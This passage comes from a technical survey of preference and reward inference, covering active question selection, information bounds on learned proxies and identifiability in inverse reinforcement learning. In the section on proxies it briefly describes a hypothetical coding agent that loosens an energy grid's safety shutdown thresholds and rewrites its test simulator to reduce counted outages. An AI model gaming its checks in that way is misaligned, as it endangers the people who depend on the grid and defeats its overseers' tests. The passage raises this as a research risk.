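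Volume removal, the earlier method that information gain displaced, can favor questions whose answers reveal nothing. It looks for a question that will eliminate as much of the probability spread over the weights as possible, whichever answer the person gives. For a pair of trajectories, the expected shares that the two answers eliminate add up to one, so the best guaranteed share is a half. A pair of identical trajectories achieves this, because every set of weights gives each answer a probability of a half. Volume removal therefore rates such a pair as a perfect question, even though the answer leaves the distribution unchanged. In practice, programs avoided these pairs only because their searches stopped at other, locally best questions. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), information gain did better both at recovering the direction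 of the true weights and at predicting answers to new questions.

Information gain can also help decide what kind of evidence to collect. A person who demonstrates a task picks one trajectory from all those they could have produced, so a demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison of two trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) tested a program that could ask for either, in eight small grid worlds with a known true reward. The best mixture began with demonstrations and refined the result with comparisons, an order that other researchers had previously set by hand.

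All these programs are greedy, meaning they choose the best single question each time. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that one would ideally plan a whole sequence, with each question depending on the earlier answers. A greedy method can fail badly when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Suppose a shopper uses a machine with two unmarked buttons, one for apples and one for oranges, and she knows which is which but the seller doesn't. He learns which fruit she prefers if he finds out both which button she presses and which button dispenses apples, but either fact alone tells him nothing about her taste. A greedy observer therefore assigns each fact a gain of zero and may never try to learn either.

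Other refinements address practical problems. *Batch Active Learning* selects several questions at a time so that people don't have to wait for a search after each answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) speeds up the search by calculating what the most informative comparison would look like instead of scoring every candidate. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights the information gain by the probability that people will respond. When a language model asks the questions, Choudhury and colleagues estimate the gain from the model's own predictions of how a person would answer. They report substantial improvements over simply prompting a model to ask good questions, both in Twenty Questions and in working out users' preferences.

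### When fewer bits are worth more

Luce's complaint that information theory takes no account of what is being measured applies here too. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* cites work by Wilde and colleagues showing that reducing entropy may be the wrong objective if the observer has a different final goal. For example, a robot might ask many questions to distinguish between sets of weights that would lead it to behave the same way.

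*Modeling the Modeler* (Payró and Piermont, 2024) gives a more general way to value experiments than counting bits. Each possible answer in an experiment narrows the subject's utility function to a set W. The paper proposes that an experiment's value should depend only on which sets it could identify, that the value of identifying one set should not depend on what another answer would have shown, and that sharper identification is never worse. An experimenter whose preferences meet these conditions, and who evaluates randomised experiments by expected utility, assigns a value τ(W) to each set and maximises the expected value of τ. If τ(W) = −log μ(W), where μ(W) is the set's prior probability, this is the expected reduction in entropy. But the framework also allows an experimenter who only wants to know whether someone is risk averse to place no value on learning how risk averse they are.

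The difference can change which question is best. Payró and Piermont compare an experiment that splits the possible utility functions evenly with one that splits them 75 to 25. The even split carries one bit and always rules out half of the possibilities. The uneven split carries 0.81 bits. It usually rules out only a quarter, but one time in four it rules out three quarters. Ranking the experiments by entropy always puts the even split first, and Payró and Piermont think this builds in an attitude to risk that rationality alone cannot justify. The seller may have a more practical reason to choose the uneven split. If he can charge either 1.5 coins extra for apples or nothing extra, he should offer them at 1.5 extra, because her answer shows whether she will pay it. If he asks the one-bit question, at 2.5 coins, and she refuses, he still doesn't know whether she would pay 1.5.

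### What a policy reveals without a map

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows what the options are. If the observer doesn't know where an action leads, the bits in the agent's behaviour may be as much about the world as about the agent's preferences.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment when the reward is known. The environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. The observer doesn't know the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and starts with a uniform prior over these probabilities. The agent follows a deterministic policy, which fixes one action for each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that if the policy is optimal for a non-constant reward function that depends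 only on the state, it carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits.

There are mⁿ such policies, and the proof shows that they divide the space of environments into mⁿ regions of equal volume. It first shows that almost every environment has just one optimal policy. The difference in total reward between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which the two policies earn different rewards, so the difference isn't zero everywhere, and ties have probability zero.

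For any two policies, suppose we swap the effects of their two actions in every state where they differ. If one policy goes left where the other goes right, then left now leads where right used to lead, and vice versa. The second policy does exactly as well in the altered environment as the first did in the original, so if the first was optimal before, the second is optimal now. Swapping coordinates preserves volume, and repeating the swap undoes it, so the two policies are optimal in equally large regions. With m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ policies. Learning which one is optimal therefore shrinks the space of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

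No prior could give a larger figure, because knowing which of mⁿ possible policies an agent follows can provide at most n log m bits about anything. The result holds whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over several steps or maximises their long-run average. It also holds for any prior that stays the same when actions swap their effects. Harwood and colleagues have not extended it to policies that use randomness or memory, to agents that observe only part of their state, or to agents that act suboptimally.

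The same symmetry has a consequence for preferences, which is an inference from their proof rather than one of their theorems. Let R be the agent's reward function, and suppose the observer doesn't know it but thinks it independent of the environment. For every non-constant reward function r, each policy is optimal in the same share of environments, so

P(π | R = r) = 1/mⁿ.

Suppose that, under an observer's prior, the probability of each policy is the same whatever the reward. By Bayes' rule, seeing only the agent's policy then does not change the observer's beliefs about the reward. The mutual information between the reward R and the policy Π is therefore zero, or I(R;Π) = 0.

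Similarly, when the machine's buttons are unmarked, the seller learns about the shopper's taste if he knows what the buttons do, and about the buttons if he knows her taste. In Harwood and colleagues' setting, an observer who knows the reward learns all n log m bits about the environment. An observer who knows the environment learns at most n log m bits about the reward, and usually fewer, because many rewards may share an optimal policy. An observer who knows neither learns n log m bits about the two together but none about the reward by itself.

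Few real observers know so little, and anyone who sees where the agent's actions take it, or knows in advance that stepping left leads left, can break the symmetry. The inference may also fail for a softmax agent, which would choose more decisively where more reward was at stake. An observer could detect this from its choice probabilities, even without knowing where any action led. Still, the result makes precise a point from the debate over revealed preference, that one cannot infer preferences from behaviour without some idea of what the agent is choosing between.

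### How much a proxy can hold

Often the purpose of collecting choices is to build a reward function that a machine can then pursue. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show that such a proxy cannot contain more information about the true reward than the data that went into it. Suppose a designer with true reward r\* sends a message M of k bits, such as a compressed record of choices, and a program constructs the proxy r̂ from M alone. Then

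k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M; r̂) ≥ I(r\*; r̂).

A message of k bits has an entropy of at most k, so it carries at most k bits of information about the true reward r\*. A proxy computed from the message cannot carry more, because processing a message cannot add information about its source (the data processing inequality). If the questions are fixed in advance, a million choices between pairs supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, however large the neural network fitted to them. If the message's length can depend on r\*, the bound applies to its average length and is slightly weaker. A proxy with 1,000 bits of information about r\* then needs a message of at least 989 bits on average.

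Marklund and colleagues conclude that, for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined over outcomes, no practical amount of data would make the proxy safe. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts on a random policy will probably fall over and do no harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will do everything it can to bring about some arbitrary state of the world, which is likely to be disastrous. They count performance as catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the results of these two. Their main theorem says that a proxy that keeps a capable agent above the threshold must satisfy

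I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†‖ε).

Here ε is roughly the true reward that comes from maximising a random reward function, adjusted upwards for its variability. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some probability of success, averaged over environments, and p is the largest of these probabilities across all outcomes. The value of p matters because the best outcome on the designer's list may be unattainable. The proxy must then rank further outcomes correctly, and on average the agent goes through about 1/p of them before it finds one it can achieve.

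They give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If its proxy counts outages, the agent may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator that tests its code. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem alone does not give such large numbers. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound comes to about 2.3 million bits, which a large company could conceivably collect. The number of bits needed depends on how rare safe outcomes are, because picking out a safe one takes fewer bits than describing it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to pick one out. Marklund and colleagues' estimate of terabytes for each outcome requires safe outcomes to be rarer than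 one in 2 to the power of several trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare, since an outcome in their model is a whole history of observations and most random histories would be nonsense, but Marklund and colleagues do not test this assumption about human preferences.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that someone dreads one blackout gives no information about how they feel about the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the outcomes in each group are always attainable or unattainable together, the factor 1/p stays as large as before. But if attainability varies independently within a group, a large group will almost always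 contain something the agent can achieve, and 1/p falls towards 1. The argument that the agent needs a prohibitive amount of data therefore depends heavily on how preferences and attainability cluster across outcomes. The theorem also requires that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes possible, and that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy without restraint.

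Even a little information can be useful if the agent's optimisation is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information lets a suitably constrained agent do better than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. The constraint keeps the agent's policy close to the uninformed ones, much as developers keep a language model close to its original version during later training.

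Marklund and colleagues' bound on safe proxies also applies only to an objective the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that keeps asking questions needs to learn only about outcomes it could bring about, so the designer does not have to rank millions of others in advance. They see this as a promising way to reduce the burden, but leave open when it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

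## Which reward functions fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer knows the environment and infers the agent's reward function from its behaviour. The environment consists of the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Knowing it breaks the symmetry that hid the reward in Harwood and colleagues' setting, but many reward functions will usually still fit the agent's behaviour, even if the observer sees its whole policy. For example, a shopper who walks to a fruit stall may want the fruit or enjoy the walk, and she may behave the same way in either case.

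### The first methods

The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the costs that a controller was minimising from its optimal decisions. Stuart Russell raised the problem for learning agents in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

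(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π contains the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and Pₐ contains them when it takes action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of reward a step from now is worth today. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state, so the inequality means that no other action would give it a higher expected total from the next state onward.

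These constraints are linear, so the reward functions that satisfy them form a region rather than a single point. The region always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell chose the reward function in the region under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This convention is reasonable, but the agent's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

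In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for mistakes by the agent. When the result of each action is certain, the method makes the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the averages in the data, such as how far the agent walks on average, this one has the highest entropy, so it builds in as little as possible beyond those averages. The method picks out one distribution, but several reward functions can still produce it.

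### Two sets of rewards for one walk

Suppose the shopper starts at home, and the stall is two steps away, with the street in between. At home and in the street she can walk on or wait where she is. Her trip ends at the stall. With γ = 0.5, here are two sets of rewards she might have:

| Action | Fruit-seeker | Stroller |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to the street | −1 | 4 |
| Wait at home | 0 | 0 |
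| Walk from the street to the stall | 10 | 0 |
| Wait in the street | 0 | −5 |

The fruit-seeker slightly dislikes leaving home and wants the fruit at the stall. The stroller likes leaving home, hates standing in the street and has no interest in fruit.

Each shopper's behaviour depends on the long-run value of each action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. For the fruit-seeker in the street, walking on is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. At home, walking is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. For the stroller, walking is worth 0 and waiting −5 in the street, and they are worth 4 and 2 at home. Walking on therefore beats waiting by 5 in the street and by 2 at home for both shoppers. A softmax chooser's probabilities depend only on these gaps. At β = 0.5, either shopper walks on 92 per cent of the time in the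 street and 73 per cent of the time at home, so we cannot tell which one she is by watching her choices.

The stroller's rewards come from the fruit-seeker's by potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any number in each state, except that it must be zero where the trip ends. Here it is 10 in the street and 0 at home. Walking into the street therefore adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the reward, walking from there to the stall subtracts 10, and waiting in the street subtracts 10 − 5 = 5. Over a whole trip, after discounting, the amount added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The total discounted reward of every plan from a given state changes by this same amount, so the differences between plans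 stay the same.

A third set of rewards also fits. If Φ is 4 at home and 10 in the street, walking on always earns 0, while waiting earns −2 at home and −5 in the street. Someone with these rewards could behave the same way without looking ahead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that such a short-sighted explanation exists for any policy that gives every action some probability. They argue that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly use it. In their view, the basic difficulty of IRL is separating the rewards an agent gets now from those it expects later.

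They also count how many numbers stay hidden. With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends on both has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. The shopper has four rewards but only two independent probabilities, so the potentials of home and street stay undetermined.

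### What a policy identifies

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which adds a second source of ambiguity. They call it S′-redistribution, and it covers any change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state:

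E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where the average runs over the possible next states S′. Suppose the stall is open on half of all days. A shopper who gets 10 from an open stall and 0 from a closed one will set out exactly as often as one who gets 5 either way. Redistribution also allows any change at all to the reward for a transition that cannot happen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known β, two reward functions give the same softmax policy exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or both. The result also holds for the maximum causal entropy policy, a later version of Ziebart's model.

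An optimal policy reveals less. It determines the reward function only up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations, which allow R₂ to replace R₁ if some function Ψ on states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ acts as the agent's new long-run value, and the condition ensures that the best actions remain the best. If the shopper never slips, she always walks on, and her fruit could be worth 10 or 1,000. She might also get nothing from walking and lose 1 whenever she waits, in which case Ψ = 0 satisfies the condition. The softmax shopper's behaviour rules out that last possibility, since a gap of 1 would make her walk on only 62 per cent of the time in either place. (The theorem assumes that an optimal agent with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them.)

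Econometricians had found much the same limit in their models of choice over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by John Rust in 1994 and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Econometricians commonly deal with it by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If the observer assumes that waiting is worth 0 everywhere, only the fruit-seeker's rewards fit. But the other rewards are ruled out by the assumption and not by the behaviour, so the observer would be wrong if the agent were a stroller.

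The theorems translate directly into bits. Let C be the class of reward functions that share the true policy, and D any data that the policy generates. The data depend on the reward function R only through its class, so

H(R | D) = H(C | D) + H(R | C).

More data can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second. Suppose the observer thinks four reward functions are equally likely: the fruit-seeker's, the stroller's, and the same two with every number doubled. He starts with two bits of uncertainty. Doubling the rewards doubles the gaps, so he can learn from a long enough record whether the numbers are doubled, which removes one bit. The other bit, whether she wants fruit or a stroll, will remain. If he initially thought fruit three times as likely as a stroll, he will still think so however many trips he observes.

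### Using the reward somewhere else

This ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward function in the class leads to one. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. In a well-known 1976 critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people adapt their decisions to government policy, so a model that only describes their past decisions can't predict how they will respond to a new policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tax on financial transactions in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To predict the tax's effects, one has to know what investors want from trading.

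Suppose roadworks now end the shopper's trip as soon as she steps outside, but stepping outside gives her the same reward as before. The fruit-seeker should stay at home, since leaving gives her a reward of −1 and no longer gets her any fruit. The stroller should still leave, for a reward of 4. An observer who has seen only the old walks cannot tell whether the shopper will leave.

If rewards depend on where an action leads, so that the reward for leaving home was for reaching an open street, then potential shaping is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided the discount factor stays the same. But the observer now needs to know the reward for going from home straight to the end of the trip. That transition was impossible before the roadworks, so redistribution allows its reward to be anything.

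Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any true reward function, any old and new transition probabilities, and any chosen set of average rewards, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives exactly those averages in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, and it concerns what the data alone can guarantee. An observer with good reason to think that similar transitions have similar rewards may do much better.

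Some other kinds of data are less ambiguous. Suppose the observer asks the shopper to choose either to walk into the street and stop there or to do nothing. If she answers by the softmax rule at β = 0.5, the fruit-seeker picks the walk 38 per cent of the time and the stroller picks it 88 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that enough noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories determine the reward of every possible transition. Only the rewards of impossible transitions, such as the one the roadworks created, remain undetermined.

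### More environments and more agents

An observer can also learn more about rewards from behaviour alone by seeing it under different conditions. Suppose the shopper has a sister with the same rewards but more patience, with a discount factor of 0.8. If both are fruit-seekers, the sister walks on from the street only 73 per cent of the time, because fruit tomorrow is worth almost as much to her as fruit today. If both are strollers, she walks on 92 per cent of the time, because patience doesn't make standing in the street any less unpleasant. Her behaviour therefore distinguishes the two reward functions, which the shopper's alone could not do. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine a reward function up to an added constant.

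Rolland and colleagues give a condition that one can check. Their agents are entropy-regularised, meaning that each maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its own choices, which leads to a form of softmax choice. For such an agent, Cao and colleagues derived the formula

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states, and v is the agent's long-run value. With one agent, v can be any function at all, and each choice of v gives a different reward function. With two agents who share a reward function, the formula must give the same r for both. This produces one linear equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the 2n values of the two agents in the n states. Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The reward function is therefore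 identified up to a constant exactly when

rank [I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ] = 2n − 1,

where the matrix stacks one such row of blocks for each action a.

The condition held in all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a grid world with 100 squares when the two agents' moves went in an unintended direction at different rates, and again when only their discount factors differed. An observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter test that allows for a known margin of error.

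Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, an observer can't identify the reward function, even up to a constant, however many agents they watch. An agent may have strong feelings about that part of the state that never affect what it does. The shopper may love sunny days, but she can't bring them about by walking or waiting. Rubinstein and Salant's example of the two cafés works the same way.

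But one can predict behaviour in a particular new environment without fully identifying the reward function, as long as watching an agent there would add no further information about it. In a grid world with changing winds, Rolland and colleagues found that each of the first four agents they observed narrowed the possible reward functions, and further agents did not. The reward function was still ambiguous, but it led to the optimal policy under new wind patterns. They found a similar result for a standard model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. When they also assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, capital and investment, they could identify the weights exactly.

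Amin and Singh consider an observer who designs the environments in which an agent acts. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity for an optimal agent whose reward depends only on its state. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so they represent the same incentives and no experiment needs to separate them. Other reward functions agree only in the environments tried so far. They prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities can eliminate this second kind of ambiguity with only a logarithmic number of experiments. The exception is an agent with no preferences, which may behave as if it had some.

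A bisection argument suggests why so few experiments are enough. Suppose the observer already knows the best and worst states and gives them rewards of 1 and 0. In every other state, he offers the agent a choice between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability 0.5 and to the worst otherwise. If the agent stays, that state's reward is at least 0.5. In the next experiment, the observer changes each state's probability to 0.75 or 0.25, whichever splits that state's remaining range. Each experiment halves the range for all the states at once, so ten experiments locate every reward to within a thousandth.

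Few observers have that much control. Amin and Singh show that when an observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time performs within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy. This greedy approach works here, unlike in the example with the two unmarked buttons, because experiments have diminishing returns.

The choice of environments can matter as much as how many there are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. A reward function learned in one layout works in both, but one learned in the other can fail when the layout changes, even after unlimited feedback. This happens because the layouts give an agent different combinations of features to choose between.

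### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Some mistakes about this process do little harm. If the shopper's β is 0.5, an observer who thinks it is 1 will infer rewards half their true size, which have the same optimal policies.

An error about her discount factor is worse. Suppose she is a fruit-seeker with γ = 0.5, and the observer correctly assumes that waiting earns her nothing but thinks that γ is 0.8. In the street, he sees that walking beats waiting by 5. He thinks waiting loses her only a fifth of the fruit's value, so he concludes that the fruit is worth 25. At home, the gap is 2, from which he infers that stepping outside has a reward of −10. His model reproduces her behaviour exactly, although the fruit is really worth 10 and stepping outside has a reward of −1. If the seller then cuts his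 portions so that the fruit gives her 40 per cent of its former reward, she will set out 56 per cent of the time, but the observer will predict 27 per cent.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some error of this kind is unavoidable, because a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology. It therefore matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to find the exact conditions under which inference based on each standard choice rule tolerates such error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that, for a very wide class of rules, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or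 the transition probabilities are enough to remove any guarantee that the inferred reward function is accurate.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that IRL usually fails. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong choice rules led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the rules became more realistic. They also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that observers' mistakes about which options the agent had were sometimes catastrophic.

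Wrong assumptions about discounting are a likely source of error when IRL is applied to people. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. With k = 1, the plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

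Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute agent follows its original plan and exercises. A naive agent joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. If an observer assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive agent pay for a membership and leave, they might conclude that the agent enjoys buying memberships.

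Knowing an agent's discount function is not enough to recover its reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents identifies their rewards only up to a modified form of potential shaping. In almost any environment where every episode must end, each reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour under the agent's own discount function but to different behaviour under another one, unless the two discount functions give the next step the same relative weight. The gym member's behaviour alone therefore cannot show what they would choose if they discounted consistently, which someone who wants to help them might need to know.

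More data help with a different problem, the error from a small sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study entropy-regularised agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. So does the excess KL divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted model predicts the agent's trajectories than the best model in the class. Earlier guarantees fell only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound to a tenth required 100 times as many trajectories, rather than 10 times as many. When the outcomes of actions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

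The guarantee covers only differences in weights that change behaviour. If two sets of weights produce the same trajectories, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat them as one. Their result also holds when the model is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the weights that best predict the agent's behaviour, which may not be the agent's own. Likewise, the observer who was wrong about the shopper's patience would become more and more certain that the fruit was worth 25.

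## Reading utility from choice probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a choice rule, such as softmax, and looks for rewards that would produce the observed behaviour under that rule. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, start from the choice probabilities instead. Suppose a shopper takes an apple 80 per cent of the time and an orange 20 per cent. Ortega and Braun ask which numbers could express how desirable each event is, and prove that three requirements determine those numbers up to a choice of units.

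### Why utility must be a logarithm

Let r(x|y) be the reward of event x given that y has happened. Ortega and Braun require that:

1. Every reward is a real number.
2. Rewards add up. The reward of drinking coffee and eating a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. (A second coffee can still be worth less than the first, since its reward is conditional on having had one already.)
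3. One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

By the third requirement, equally probable events have equal rewards, so the reward must be some increasing function f of the probability. If the coffee has probability p and the croissant has probability q given the coffee, the two together have probability pq. The second requirement then becomes

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

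A logarithm has this property, and Ortega and Braun show that no other increasing function does, with an argument modelled on Shannon's derivation of entropy. Applying the equation repeatedly gives f(pⁿ) = n f(p). Now take any two probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1. For every whole number n, there is a whole number m such that pⁿ lies between qᵐ and qᵐ⁺¹. Taking logarithms, log p / log q must lie between m/n and (m + 1)/n. Since f preserves order, n f(p) also lies between m f(q) and (m + 1) f(q), so f(p)/f(q) lies between the same two fractions. These are only 1/n apart, and n can be as large as one likes, so the two ratios are equal. Therefore

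r(x|y) = k log P(x|y),

where k is any positive constant.

Information theorists call −log P(x) the information content, or surprise, of x, so a reward is a negative surprise. An event that is certain to happen has a reward of 0, and every other event has a negative reward. With natural logarithms and k = 1, the shopper's apple has a reward of −0.22 and her orange −1.61, a gap of 1.39. The constant k corresponds to 1/β in softmax choice. If the seller knows that her β is 0.7, he can set k to 1/0.7, and the gap becomes about 2, the difference between utilities of 6 and 4. The conversion therefore inverts softmax choice, but Ortega and Braun derive it from requirements on utility rather than from a theory of how people make mistakes.

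### Expected utility as a negative cross-entropy

Ortega and Braun apply the conversion to an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment. The agent has a probability distribution P over whole histories, which contains both the probabilities of its own actions and its predictions of what it will observe. The environment produces observations according to its own distribution, Q. The histories that actually occur follow a third distribution, G, which takes the actions from P and the observations from Q. The agent's expected reward (with k = 1) is

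E[r] = Σ G(h) log P(h),

where the sum runs over histories h. This is the negative of the cross-entropy between G and P, the average surprise of someone who expects P while G is happening. It can be split into three parts:

E[r] = −H(actions) − H(observations) − D(Q‖P).

H(actions) measures the randomness of the agent's behaviour, H(observations) measures the randomness of the environment, and D(Q‖P) measures how far the agent's predictions are from the environment's true probabilities. An agent thus does best when it acts predictably, in a predictable environment that it understands. (Ortega and Braun define utility as reward per step, so they divide all of this by the number of steps.)

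In one example, an agent calls heads or tails while a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The agent estimates the probability of heads from past tosses and always calls the side it thinks more likely, so its actions have no entropy. Before the first toss, it gives heads a probability of one half, and its expected reward is −0.69. Once it has learned the coin's bias, its expected reward rises to −0.33. It can't do any better, because the remaining 0.33 is the entropy of the coin.

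### Probable events and wanted events

One objection is that people often expect things they don't want. A person can be sure it will rain on their wedding day without wanting it to. In the coin example, the formula gives heads a reward of −0.11 and tails −2.30 even if the agent only predicts the coin. The formula also ignores whether the agent's calls are right. An agent that had learned the bias but called tails every time would have the same expected reward, since its actions would be just as predictable.

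One can reply that the conversion should apply only to the agent's own actions, and later versions of the theory support this reading. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, distinguish propensities, the probabilities with which a system produces its outputs, from plausibilities, the probabilities it gives to its inputs. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, state the requirements for events "between which the decision-maker can choose". It is much more reasonable to infer that someone prefers the more probable of two events when they can choose between them. A behaviourist such as Binmore would say that choosing one more often is all "prefer" means.

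The reply deals with the rain, but it also makes the cross-entropy result much less interesting. Without the observations, only −H(actions) remains, and any agent that always does the same thing gets the maximum of 0. We should expect this if an agent's behaviour defines its utilities, because the agent then can't fail to do what it wants.

Some difficulties remain even for actions. Under the third requirement, taking an apple or an orange is more desirable than taking an apple because it is more probable, even for a shopper who has no use for oranges. More importantly, an agent may take an action often out of habit rather than preference, like a shopper who always reaches for the front of the crate.

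### Choice with a default

Ortega and Braun's related model of limited rationality makes room for habit. The agent starts with a default policy π₀, which it follows if it does not deliberate, and departs from it only if the gain in utility is worth the cost. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, have it choose the policy π that maximises

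Σ π(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(π‖π₀),

which is expected utility minus the KL divergence from the default, divided by β. (The KL divergence uses natural logarithms here.) They take the form of the cost from physics, where compressing a gas to a fraction p of its volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p. Whether real deliberation costs follow the same law is an empirical matter. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) assumes that everything that limits an agent's deliberation can be condensed into the single parameter β.

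To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(b) exp(βU(b)).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

U(a) = (1/β) [log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z].

Substituting this for U(a) in the objective makes π₀ cancel, which leaves

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(π‖π\*).

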